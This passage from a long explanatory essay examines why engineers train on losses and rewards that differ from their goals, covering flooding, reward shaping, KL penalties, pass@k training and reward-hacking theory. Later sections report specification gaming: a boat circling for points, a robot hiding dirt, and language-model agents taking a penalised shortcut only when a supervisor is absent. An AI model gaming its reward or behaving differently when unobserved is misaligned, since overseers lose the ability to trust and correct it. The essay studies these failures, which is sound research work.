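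The gains were largest on noisy data. When Ishida and colleagues flipped 10% of the labels in a small artificial dataset with a wavy boundary between classes, flooding raised test accuracy from 78.5% to 85.8%. Early stopping alone achieved much of the same gain, reaching 83.9%. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, flooding raised accuracy from 88.1% to 89.6% in a setup with altered copies of the images and a falling learning rate, but made no real difference in a plainer setup. The best result on each of the five image benchmarks came from a setup that included flooding.

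At the flood levels that worked best, the networks often still got every training example right. Those designers were happy with zero training errors but did not want the training loss to reach zero.

The formula in the code is now |L − b| + b, which is lowest when L equals b. A defender of the written loss could point out that training still lowers this formula, but it is hard to believe that anyone wants an average cross-entropy of 0.03. Ishida and colleagues chose b by trying a range of values and keeping the one with the best accuracy on held-out data.

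In 2024, Holland and Nakatani, in *Soft ascent-descent as a stable and flexible alternative to flooding*, pointed out that flooding controls only the average loss, so very bad predictions on some examples can offset very confident ones on others. Their method, SoftAD, pulls the loss ℓᵢ of each example towards a threshold θ by minimising

θ + (1/n)·Σᵢ ρ(ℓᵢ − θ), with ρ(x) = √(x² + 1) − 1

On CIFAR-10, the final test loss exceeded the training loss by 3.27 with ordinary training, 1.24 with flooding and 1.17 with SoftAD. SoftAD had about the same accuracy as flooding and a lower test loss on all four image datasets.

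Holland and Nakatani say that nobody yet knows how to set the threshold, and that any good answer will probably depend on how the user chooses to trade one measure of performance against another. A threshold set this way would reflect the balance the designer wants between accuracy and loss on new data, but it still wouldn't show that the designer wants any particular training loss.

### Shaped rewards

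When a reward comes too rarely for an agent to learn from, designers usually add smaller rewards for progress, which is called reward shaping. These added rewards can teach the agent behaviour the designers did not want. Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles around the starting point.

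Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds to each move from s to s′ the reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, which reduces the value of later rewards. Over a whole episode, the discounted sum of these extras is

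[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(T−1)[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_(T−1))] = γ^T·Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials between the first and the last cancel, because each appears once with a plus and once with a minus. If the final state has potential zero, the shaping rewards total −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. The same holds for an endless episode with γ below 1 and bounded potentials, because γ^T shrinks to zero as T grows. The agent's actions can't change that total, so shaping shifts the value of every policy from a given start by the same amount and doesn't change which policy is best.

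*Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on the paper, shows the difference with a bicycle that starts at the first of four positions on a road, with the goal just beyond the fourth. Each move between positions gives a reward of −1, the final move into the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. A simple bonus adds 3 for each forward move between positions. The potential-based version assigns potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 to the positions and 9 to the goal, so it adds 3 for each forward move between positions and subtracts 3 for each backward move.

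| Route | Original reward | With a simple bonus | With potentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| Going back once on the way | 95 | 107 | 104 |
| Going back twice | 93 | 108 | 102 |

With the simple bonus, the bicycle earns more the more often it turns back. With potentials, every route that reaches the goal gains exactly 9, so the direct route stays 2 ahead of the next. Ng and colleagues also prove that any other kind of change, apart from rescaling the whole reward by a positive factor, can make a worse policy come out best in some environment.

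On the definition that Bowling and colleagues use, a reward expresses a goal if it ranks policies as the goal does. The original and shaped rewards rank policies in the same way, so either both express the designer's goal or neither does. The potential encodes a guess about how promising each state is. For example, in a grid where moves succeed about 80% of the time, Klassen describes setting Φ(s) to minus the estimated number of moves to the goal state, which is the distance divided by 0.8.

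A bad guess slows learning without changing which policy is best. Müller and Kudenko (2025) stress in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that how much shaping helps depends on the agent's starting estimates and the size of the other rewards.

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two agents that keep a table of Q-values, which are estimates of the future reward from each action in each state. One agent receives shaping rewards, while the other receives none but starts with Φ(s) added to its Q-values. Given the same experiences, the two make identical updates, and under almost all the usual rules for choosing actions they also behave identically. The designer could therefore remove the shaping rewards and add the values of Φ to the starting table instead. It would be odd to call those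 values part of the agent's goal in one program and a first guess in the other.

Shaping is only as safe as the reward it is added to. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, trained a simulated robot that could carry dirt to a bin or hide it under a rug. The main reward came from a sensor that could not distinguish the two, and Osei added potential-based shaping to help the robot find the dirt. The robot learned to cover two patches and delivered none. Osei then trained a second robot with an added penalty for covering dirt or for still holding it at the end. This robot covered nothing and delivered two of the four patches, though it also had demonstrations of honest cleaning and more training, so the penalty may not explain all of the improvement. The second robot's written reward therefore had three parts: a proxy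 for cleanliness, a training aid, and a penalty for things the designer did not want the robot to do.

### A loss that does not measure performance

Policy-gradient methods, a common family of reinforcement-learning algorithms, use a loss whose value hardly matters. The agent acts for a while and records each action a, the state s it was in, and the return R, the total reward from that episode. The program then minimises

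−(1/n)·Σ R·log π(a|s)

where π(a|s) is the probability that the current policy gives to that action. The purpose of this formula is to have the right slope. On fresh data from the current policy, its gradient is on average exactly minus the gradient of the expected return, so one small step downhill tends to make the policy better.

Suppose an agent chooses between route A, which takes one minute, and route B, which takes two, and its return is minus the number of minutes. If it chooses A with probability p, its average return is −p − 2(1 − p) = p − 2, which rises by 1 for each unit of p. Let q be the share of A in the recorded data. The average loss is then

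q·log p + 2(1 − q)·log(1 − p)

and its slope in p is q/p − 2(1 − q)/(1 − p). When the data are fresh, q = p and the slope is 1 − 2 = −1, the exact opposite of the slope of the return.

The loss can rise as the agent improves. On fresh data it is −1.04 at p = 0.5 and −0.56 at p = 0.9. Reusing old data causes a worse problem. If the agent happened to choose A every time, the loss on that batch is log p, and a program that kept minimising it would push p towards zero. The loss would fall towards minus infinity, and the agent would end up taking the slower route every time. OpenAI's *Extra Material*, part of its Spinning Up tutorial, warns students that pushing this loss down on a single batch usually causes such a collapse. It tells them that "The loss function means nothing" and that they should watch the average return instead.

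When an update lowers the loss on the data that produced it, the policy has on balance become more likely to repeat the actions with high returns, and a small enough step based on enough data should raise the expected return. But the size of the fall in the loss isn't enough to predict how much the return will rise, or whether it will visibly rise at all. For example, suppose a robot arm receives a reward of 1 if every movement is accurate to a millimetre and 0 otherwise. An update that cuts its error from ten millimetres to five may lower the loss, but the reward will still be 0.

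A designer who wants short journeys wants high returns, or something close to them. The formula with the logarithm is there only to produce a gradient, and the designer would replace it with any formula that produced a more reliable gradient.

### The KL penalty

The best case for an added term that expresses what designers want comes from language models. Developers first train a model π₀ to predict text and then fine-tune it to earn a reward r(x) for each text x that it writes. The reward often comes from a second model that predicts people's preferences. The developers usually maximise

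J(π) = E[r(x)] − β·KL(π, π₀)

where E[r(x)] is the average reward of the new model π. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is the average of log(π(x)/π₀(x)) over texts that π writes. It is zero when the two models are the same and grows as they move apart, and β sets how much it counts.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that the penalty does more than keep the model near texts on which the reward is trustworthy. Without the penalty, the best policy is to write the single highest-scoring text every time, even though people who ask for a story don't all want the same one, however good it is. They say that developers would not want such a policy even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

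With the penalty, the best model is

π\*(x) = π₀(x)·exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, rearrange the formula to get r(x) = β·log(π\*(x)/π₀(x)) + β·log Z, and put that into J. The terms in π₀ cancel, which leaves

J(π) = β·log Z − β·KL(π, π\*)

Since Z does not depend on π, J is highest when π = π\*. π\* has the form of Bayes' rule, with π₀ as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) uses the same result for agents that act over many steps.

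Suppose the starting model gives answer A with probability 0.9 and answer B with probability 0.1, A earns a reward of 0 and B a reward of 1, and β = 1. The unnormalised weights are 0.9·e⁰ = 0.9 for A and 0.1·e¹ ≈ 0.27 for B. Dividing each by their sum, about 1.17, gives A a probability of about 0.77 and B about 0.23. This mixture has J ≈ 0.16, while the unchanged model has J = 0.1. A model that always answers B earns the highest reward but has J = 1 − log 10 ≈ −1.30.

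If developers want that mixture, the penalty helps define what they want. Korbak and colleagues take this view. They separate choosing a distribution that specifies the desired behaviour from training a model to match it. In another of their examples, a developer wants a chatbot that never swears but otherwise talks as before. The desired distribution is then π₀ with the swearing removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up, which combines a constraint with a preference for the old way of talking.

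Whether the view is right depends on what A is. If A and B are two decent openings to a story and B is a little better, 77% and 23% may be a sensible mixture. If A is an insult, no developer wants the model to produce it 77% of the time, and the target is that high only because the starting model produced the insult so often. The penalty is easier to defend for answers with equal rewards, because it keeps them in their original proportions, which a developer might well want. Korbak and colleagues concede that in translation or summarisation people arguably care only about the single best output, though they see other uses for the full distribution.

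The way developers use the penalty also counts against a purely Bayesian reading. Someone with a distribution in mind would have to know β, and Korbak and colleagues admit that their account offers little help in choosing such settings. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that in practice an explicit penalty often has much the same effect as early stopping, where training ends once the model has moved a set distance from π₀. It also cites a finding that the penalty produced more proxy reward at a given distance but no more true reward.

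### Telling them apart

The same KL penalty can be one developer's definition of good behaviour and another's brake on training, so a term's formula does not settle what it expresses. A useful test is whether the designer would drop the term if another method produced an equally good model without it. Someone using weight decay, early stopping, flooding, potential-based shaping or a policy-gradient loss normally would, which makes it a training aid, even if a belief about the problem guided its design. A penalty on large weights can express a statistician's sincere belief, and the ban on swearing is a constraint the developer actually holds. Osei's penalty for hiding dirt expresses a preference, and so does the KL penalty of a developer who wants varied text, because neither designer would accept a model without the property the term protects.

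Some written losses therefore do contain terms that express what designers want. This is consistent with the argument's first premise, which is only that designers *often* train on a loss they do not value for its own sake. But even a term the designer cares about is usually multiplied by a coefficient such as λ or β, which sets how much of one thing training will give up for another. Engineers who choose that coefficient by trying several values and keeping the best model need not endorse the trade-off it sets, so the loss as a whole can still misstate what they want.

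## If designers could write down their goal exactly, would it be the best loss?

Someone who thinks that a loss expresses its designers' goal can reply that engineers would train on their exact goal if they could state it in a form that training can handle. They use the hinge loss because an error count has no slope to follow, and they add penalties and bonuses because training goes badly without them. On this view, the losses they write today are imperfect attempts to write down what they want.

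Researchers can test this reply on a task where they know the exact measure of success. They can train one system on that measure and another on something else, then compare the two by that measure. If the reply is right, the first system should do better.

### Weighting missed pneumonia

Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, ran a test of this kind on chest X-rays. A false alarm about pneumonia is an inconvenience, while a missed case can cost a life, and they supposed that a miss is 99 times as bad. The obvious way to build this into a network is to multiply the loss on every X-ray that shows pneumonia by 99, and engineers often use weights like this. The alternative is to train with ordinary cross-entropy, as if all mistakes mattered equally, and bring in the 99 afterwards. If q_y is the probability that the trained network gives to diagnosis y, and w_y is the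 weight on that diagnosis, the adjusted prediction is

p_y = w_y·q_y / Σ_k w_k·q_k

With two possible diagnoses, this turns a 5% chance of pneumonia into a prediction of 84%, and the system reports pneumonia whenever the original chance is above 1%. The spam filter's designers can likewise put their factor of twenty into either the loss or the cut-off.

Autor and colleagues used 91,324 X-rays, each labelled with one disease or with none, and repeated the experiment with a different disease as the most important one. They also tried the CIFAR-10 photographs and CIFAR-100, a similar set with a hundred classes, and gave the extra weight to the class hardest to recognise (cats in CIFAR-10, maple trees in CIFAR-100). They trained each version five times, and the table gives the average of the best results on test images. The decision score counts correct answers, with 99 times the credit for the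 emphasised class.

| Emphasised class | Weighted loss, trained with weights | Weighted loss, adjusted afterwards | Reduction | Decision score, with weights → adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7.0% | 0.292 → 0.309 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.2% | 0.355 → 0.363 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.5% | 0.333 → 0.333 |
| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.4% | 0.597 → 0.597 |
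| Cat | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27.3% | 0.988 → 0.989 |
| Maple tree | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15.4% | 0.960 → 0.969 |

In every row, the networks trained without the weights ended with a lower weighted loss than the networks trained to minimise it. For pneumonia, this was true in all five runs and at every stage of training.

The last column shows smaller changes in the decision score, which is closer to what a hospital wants. For two of the diseases, the score did not change at all. Weighted cross-entropy is a surrogate for that score, so the large percentages for cats and maple trees mainly show that training on a formula can be a poor way to lower its value.

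The weights still have to be used at some point. When Autor and colleagues left the predictions of the networks trained without weights unadjusted, those networks did worse on the weighted loss than the networks trained with weights. A designer who uses the ordinary loss still cares more about missed pneumonia than about false alarms, but acts on that preference after training.

### Choosing and learning

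The unweighted loss is no easier to optimise in the usual sense, because both losses are smooth and convex functions of the predictions and give gradient descent a slope to follow. A network that had learned everything the images reveal would also give the same diagnoses with either method.

Autor and colleagues explain the result by dividing the network's task into two parts: learning how likely each disease is, given the image, and choosing what to output, given those probabilities. They offer this as a way of analysing the loss and do not claim that the network works in two steps. The weights reward the right choices, but they can reduce the benefit of learning the probabilities.

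For example, suppose that half the X-rays in some group show pneumonia and that the network can't yet tell which. Pneumonia has a weight of 1.98 and its absence a weight of 0.02, a ratio of 99 to 1 with an average of 1. The best output is then 99% for every image, and the average loss is 0.056. Now suppose the network learns to divide the group into two equal parts, one with a 90% chance of pneumonia and the other with a 10% chance. The best outputs become 99.9% and 92%, and the loss falls to 0.039. With equal weights, the same discovery would cut the loss from 0.69 to 0.33, which is about twenty times as large a fall. The overall scale of a loss matters little because engineers set the learning rate to suit it, but the weighted loss also falls by a smaller proportion, 31% compared with 53%.

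The weights have the opposite effect on images whose chance of pneumonia is already below about 1%, making further distinctions more valuable. Autor and colleagues accept that weighting might therefore help on tasks where early learning is very easy. Only 0.3% of their training images show pneumonia, so their account may explain the cat result better than the pneumonia result.

Statisticians have found another reason to leave the designer's priorities out of training. Suppose a baker must decide how many loaves to make each day. The baker can fit a model of demand to past sales and then work out the most profitable number, or can aim at profit directly by tuning the model until its recommendations would have earned the most in the past. *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (2023) proves, for a broad class of problems, that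 the first method gives better decisions when there are enough data and some version of the model is true. The second method gives better decisions when no version is true. In *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization*, Hu, Kallus and Mao (2020) proved that when the cost is linear in the decision, as in choosing a route when travel times are uncertain, the first method approaches the best possible decisions significantly faster as data accumulate.

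Autor and colleagues consider a similar explanation, based on a classical theorem about unweighted estimates, but reject it because it would predict that unweighted training does better even without the adjustment. That objection doesn't apply to the baker's first method, because it includes its own adjustment, from predicted demand to the number of loaves. So both causes may contribute to the pneumonia result.

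The result may also be partly due to the settings. On CIFAR, Autor and colleagues changed only the weights, and a learning rate that works well for ordinary training may work less well for weighted training. Earlier work by three of them on detecting pneumonia, a task with only two classes, found small effects.

### A bird looking for worms

Reinforcement learning provides an older case with a much larger gap. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, asked whether an agent's goals should be the same as its designer's, and complained that researchers seldom ask. They use two separate variables. The designer's reward R_E scores the agent's behaviour, and the internal reward R_I is the one the agent tries to maximise. The designer's task is to find

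R_I\* = argmax over R of E[return measured by R_E, for an agent that maximises R]

This is now called the optimal reward problem. R_E is one of the candidates for R, so the best internal reward can't do worse than R_E. It is less obvious that any other candidate would ever do better.

In their main test environment, a simulated bird lives on a small grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. R_E is 1 when the bird eats a worm and 0 otherwise. In one experiment, the bird can't see the worm until they are on the same square, and it keeps no record of which corridors it has checked since it last ate. The agents' results over 200,000 steps were as follows.

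| Agent | Worms per step | Steps per worm |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises the designer's reward | 0.0000086 | about 116,000 |
| Moves at random | 0.0060 | 167 |
| Maximises the best internal reward | 0.0745 | 13 |
| Unbounded: remembers where it has looked | 0.1153 | 9 |

The bird that tried to maximise exactly what its designer wanted did about 700 times worse than one that moved at random. It planned far ahead, but its model of the world left out the facts it needed to find food.

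The best internal reward that Sorg and colleagues found was

R_I = 0.147·E + 0.989·(1 − 1/c)

where E is 1 when the bird has just eaten and 0 otherwise, and c is the number of steps since it last took the same action in the same situation. The second term is a recency bonus. It is 0 for an action the bird took on the previous step, 0.9 for one it last took ten steps ago, and close to 1 for one it has not tried for a long time. The bonus keeps the bird moving on to places it has not visited lately, which is a sensible way to look for a worm it can't see. Its coefficient is nearly seven times that of eating, although the designer cares only about worms. Unlike potential-based shaping, a bonus of this kind can change which policy is best.

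Another experiment shows when the benefit disappears. The bird could see the worm from anywhere, but could plan only d steps ahead. If d is 3 and the worm is six steps away, no plan the bird considers reaches food, so under R_E all its actions look equally good and it picks among them at random. With the recency bonus, it searches systematically until the worm comes within range. The longest journey to a worm takes eight steps, so when d is 8 the bird can always find a plan that reaches one, and R_E produces the best possible behaviour. When d is 0 the bird doesn't plan, and no reward helps. In between, the best internal reward sometimes helped as much as planning two steps further ahead.

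How the agent's reward should differ from the designer's depends on the agent's limitations. Sorg and colleagues built another world with a dark room in the middle, where the agent couldn't tell two squares apart. The agent with R_E kept walking in and out of the same side of the room because it predicted that it would come out on the other. The best internal reward included a penalty for places where the agent's predictions were poor, although avoiding such places was not part of the designer's goal. With this reward, the agent took the longer route around the room and ate 0.0895 worms per step instead of 0.0138.

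### Eight attempts instead of one

These are toy worlds from 2010, but something similar happens with language models. Developers often train them on problems with checkable answers and reward each correct attempt. This directly maximises pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is right. Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, trained models instead to maximise pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If a model solves a problem with probability p, then

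pass@8 = 1 − (1 − p)⁸

and the slope of this in p is 8(1 − p)⁷. The slope is about 7.5 when p is 0.01 and about 0.06 when p is 0.5, so training on pass@8 concentrates on problems that the model nearly always gets wrong.

On a set of visual reasoning puzzles that were hard for small models, Gemma 2 (9B) reached a pass@1 of 2.0% when trained on pass@1 and 26.7% when trained on pass@8. For Llama 3.1 (8B), the figures were 3.3% and 29.7%. A developer who wanted either model to be right on the first try would therefore have done better to train it on pass@8.

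On easier problems the result was reversed. On a mathematics benchmark, Gemma reached a pass@1 of 22.2% when trained on pass@1 and 20.7% when trained on pass@8. Llama reached 51.2% and 48.6%. Programming problems showed the same pattern. However, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, found that training on pass@k raised pass@1, whereas ordinary training stalled. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains how training on pass@k can lower pass@1. All the problems share one set of parameters, so an update that helps with some can hurt others, and pass@k changes how much each problem counts.

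Walder and Karkhanis also trained a model on pass@8 for 1,500 steps and then switched to pass@1. Its final pass@1 was as good as that of a model trained on pass@1 throughout, and it did better when allowed several attempts. Here the exact measure was a good loss for the later part of training but not for all of it.

### What experts do with the exact measure in hand

Sorg and colleagues found their internal rewards with a computer search that scored each candidate by how many worms its agent ate. Engineers usually choose rewards by hand. In the food-and-water world of Booth and colleagues, the 30 experts knew the exact measure of success and could have used it as the reward. Every available algorithm could learn from it, but 97% of the experts added rewards or penalties for other things.

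Of the experts, 53% wrote rewards that failed to encode the task. Twenty-two experts tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid at least when food and water were close together. Of these, 15 (68%) had overfitted, by which Booth and colleagues mean that they had tried and abandoned a reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. With one algorithm, a participant's abandoned reward kept the agent fed for an average of 28 out of 200 steps during training, compared with 0.2 for the submitted reward. Booth and colleagues ran these tests with standard settings rather than the experts' own, so some of the submitted rewards may have worked better with the settings the experts chose.

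These experts might have done better to use the goal itself as the reward, but whether it was the best reward depended on the learning algorithm. The researchers also tried each of 107 rewards that the experts had written at some point with four algorithms, keeping the task and the goal the same. The exact measure of the goal was the best reward for two of the algorithms, and other rewards beat it for the other two.

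Booth and colleagues recommend that engineers define the reward twice, once to state the problem and once as a setting that helps the algorithm learn. These two definitions correspond to R_E and R_I.

### Mixing means into the end

A reward that differs even slightly from the designer's goal can also do great damage. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) begins with the example of Alice, whose AI assistant sees her choose vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. In the second case, an assistant that assumes she enjoys them will cook them more often, when it should be looking for a healthier ice cream.

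Their formal example has three states. The agent starts in a common state, where the reward is 0 and each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability ε. If it succeeds, it moves to an intermediate state, the means, where the reward is −1 and it can stay indefinitely. One more move takes it to the end, where it receives a large reward M before returning to the common state.

Let ε be 0.01 and M be 100. A full round takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or 0.97 per step, which is the best any agent can do. Suppose the designer sets the reward at the means to 2 instead of −1, as encouragement. A full round then earns 102, or 1 per step, but staying at the means earns 2 per step, so the best policy under the written reward is to stay there forever. That policy earns −1 per step under the designer's true reward, which is the worst possible result.

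Marklund and colleagues describe the mistake as conflating reward with value. The value V of a state measures the future reward an agent can expect from there, compared with the average. A written reward r̂ conflates the two if, apart from a change of scale and an added constant,

r̂ = (1 − β)·r + β·V

for some β above zero, where r is the true reward. In the example V is about 97 at the means, so a β of only 0.03 produces the fatal reward of 2. They prove that for any fixed β, however small, the best policy under r̂ is to stay at the means once M is large enough and ε small enough.

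Designers can make this mistake by adding bonuses for progress, and learned rewards can contain it too. People who compare two short clips of an agent's behaviour tend to prefer the one that ends in a promising position. Marklund and colleagues show that, under a simple model of such choices, a common method for learning rewards recovers V itself, up to a constant, so β is 1. They also describe an agent that other researchers trained on a learned reward to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The agent had to climb a ladder on the way to a key to finish the level, but it stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely.

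The bird's recency bonus also rewards a means, since exploring matters only because it leads to worms. But the bonus falls to zero when the bird repeats an action, so the bird can't collect it by standing still, and Sorg and colleagues chose its size by counting worms. Marklund and colleagues expect trouble mainly where the end is hard to revisit and the means is easy, as in their example. Sorg's bird could eat again soon after a meal. Marklund and colleagues have proved their result only for that one example.

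### Learners without limits

In each case where another loss beats the exact goal, the learner is limited in some way. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an unbounded agent would not need a separate internal reward, because it could maximise the designer's reward directly, and their results at a planning depth of 8 fit this. Autor and colleagues say that if a system could learn perfectly, adjusting its predictions afterwards would be enough to get the best possible decisions. The advantage in the baker's problem also comes from limited data, since both methods lead to the best decision when the data is unlimited and the model is true.

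Better learners also make a mistaken reward more dangerous. A weak agent in the three-state example might never discover that staying at the means yields the most reward, but a perfect one would. So where designers can write down their exact goal, the case for training on it should get stronger as learners improve. It won't be conclusive while learners have finite data and computing power, and the pass@1 results show that these limits still mattered for language models in 2025.

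A defender of the original reply could say that a limited learner is one of the things that can make a goal hard to optimise. The bird's designer would then have had a hard goal, even though it was a single line of code. But if "hard to optimise" covers every case in which another loss works better, the reply means only that designers would train on their exact goal whenever no other loss gave better results. Designers who care only about results could agree to that and still have no reason to value the loss for its own sake.

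## What does specification gaming show that surrogate losses do not?

Engineers who train a spam filter on a surrogate loss know it is a substitute. In specification gaming, designers expect a high score to bring the result they want, and they learn otherwise only when they see how the trained system behaves. Surrogate losses therefore support the argument's first premise, that designers often train on a formula they do not value for its own sake. Gaming supports the second, that a system can score well on the formula and still produce results its designers did not want.

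### The boat race

The best-known case dates from 2016, when researchers at OpenAI were training agents to play video games, including a boat race called CoastRunners. Most people would say the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but players score by hitting targets along the route, not by progressing around the course. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the team assumed the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race, and they included the game in an internal benchmark of how well learning systems handle racing games.

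The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets just as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. But the agent scored 20% more on average than human players, and more than any boat could score by completing the course normally. The learning algorithm had worked well, because circling in the lagoon was better than racing by the measure in the code.

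In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) give the usual definition of the term, which is behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". They had collected about 60 examples by then. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm turned the red block upside down instead. In another, researchers wanted a simulated robot to learn to walk, but it exploited a bug in the simulator by hooking its legs together and sliding along the ground.

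Krakovna and colleagues describe the boat's points as a shaping reward, while OpenAI mentions only the game's own score, not an added bonus. People who add a shaping reward know that it is not what they want, much like engineers who choose a surrogate loss. OpenAI's team, by contrast, says it thought the score was a fair measure of racing. On either account, nobody foresaw what the boat would do in the lagoon, so knowing that a reward is a stand-in is not enough to prevent gaming.

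### Hackable pairs of rewards

In 2022, Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. They compare two rewards, which can be a proxy and the true reward that measures what the designer wants. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected totals of the two rewards under a policy π. The pair is hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

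J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In other words, some change of policy raises one reward and lowers the other.

Their example is a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner cares about all three rooms equally, so the true reward is 1 for each clean room. Suppose the proxy reward is 1 for cleaning the attic and nothing for the other rooms. Three of the robot's possible policies compare as follows.

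| Rooms cleaned | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Bedroom and kitchen | 0 | 2 |
| Attic | 1 | 1 |
| All three | 1 | 3 |

A robot that switches from the first policy to the second gains proxy reward and loses true reward, so the pair is hackable. But a robot trained on this proxy might instead learn the third policy, which gets the highest possible proxy reward and leaves the whole house clean.

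A proxy can even leave out a room without becoming hackable. If the proxy gives 1 for the attic and 1 for the bedroom, any change that raises it means at least one more of those two rooms is clean. At worst, the robot also stops cleaning the kitchen, so the true reward never falls.

Safe proxies like this one exist only because the robot has a short list of fixed choices. The main theorem of Skalse and colleagues covers any set of policies that contains an open set, which roughly means that the agent can slightly adjust its action probabilities in every direction. On such a set, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all the policies the same way or one of them is the same for every policy.

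A second version of the house shows why. Let the attic, bedroom and kitchen be worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to the owner, and let the proxy give 1 for each. While the robot has to make definite choices, this pair is unhackable, because any two rooms are worth more than any one. Now let the robot clean each room with some probability. If it raises its chance of cleaning the attic from 50% to 80% and lowers its chance of cleaning the kitchen from 50% to 30%, then

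change in proxy reward = 0.3 − 0.2 = +0.1

change in true reward = 0.3 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = −0.1

An agent's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it does each thing. Unless two rewards use the same relative weights, some small shift from doing one thing to doing another will raise one expected reward and lower the other.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* proves that the theorem still holds when the set includes only policies that are close to the best by the proxy, so designers cannot avoid the problem by assuming that a good learning algorithm will not end up with bad policies. For finite sets of policies, however, a safe proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward nearly always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a missing condition to the original theorem, which excludes sets whose policies differ along only one dimension of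 behaviour.

Skalse and colleagues suggest that learned rewards may be best viewed as aids to training rather than as specifications for a machine to maximise. They concede that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts a proxy reward and a true reward as a hackable pair if some behaviour scores low on the proxy but high on the true reward, even if training would never find that behaviour, such as a robot solving climate change while learning to wash dishes. They also stress that a hackable pair is far from certain to produce hacking.

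For the same reason, hackability can't distinguish gaming from the ordinary use of a surrogate loss. Going from spam filter A to spam filter B in the first example lowers the average loss from 0.67 to 0.10 but raises the number of errors from zero to one, so cross-entropy and the error count are also a hackable pair. Engineers use cross-entropy anyway because the changes that training actually makes usually improve both. In the boat race, training raised the score without producing good racing, and the gap was so large that the team rejected the result.

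*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition closer to this. It starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving, and requires the proxy to be correlated with the true reward under that policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy does. If the true reward is for finishing races and the base policy is human play, the boat in the lagoon is clearly reward hacking. A spam filter is not reward hacking if it makes slightly more errors than the best possible filter but far fewer than the one it replaced.

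### Watching a gap open during training

The OpenAI researchers discovered the lagoon by accident. Others have since built small worlds to study such problems deliberately. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) designed a set for simple agents in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, and Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned them into text for language models in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*. In some of these worlds, the agent earns an observed reward while a hidden reward scores what the researchers intended. The researchers know both rewards in advance and can watch what training does to each.

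One world is a simplified boat race. Arrows mark a circuit, and the agent earns observed reward for entering an arrow tile in the right direction. The hidden reward measures progress around the circuit. Çağatan and Zhao trained open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the observed reward. Before training, the models did badly on both rewards and showed no such gap between them. During training, they learned to step onto a single arrow tile, step back and repeat.

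The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models ended with an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near zero. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, completed laps without any training in this world, with an observed reward of 24 and a hidden reward of 48. So the observed reward was nearly the same for going around the circuit as for going nowhere. In CoastRunners, by contrast, going in circles earned more than racing could.

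Çağatan and Zhao explain the loop as a failure of exploration. The models were competent enough to find a nearby source of reward at once and then never tried a full lap, so training had nothing better to reinforce. In another of their worlds, a shortcut is penalized only when a supervisor is present, and the models learned to take it when the supervisor was away. Giving credit for individual steps, encouraging exploration through prompts and providing a longer record of past moves all failed to prevent this.

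People may not notice that a reward fails to distinguish good behaviour from bad until they compare the two directly. Before training the cleaning robot that hid dirt under a rug, Osei programmed two robots by hand and ran them on 20 random layouts. The robot that hid any dirt it found had an average sensor score of 24.0 and delivered none to the bin. The robot that carried dirt to the bin scored 23.9 and delivered an average of 3.6 of the four patches. Hiding dirt takes one action and delivering it takes many, so training on the sensor unsurprisingly led to hiding.

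### Language models that exploit their tests

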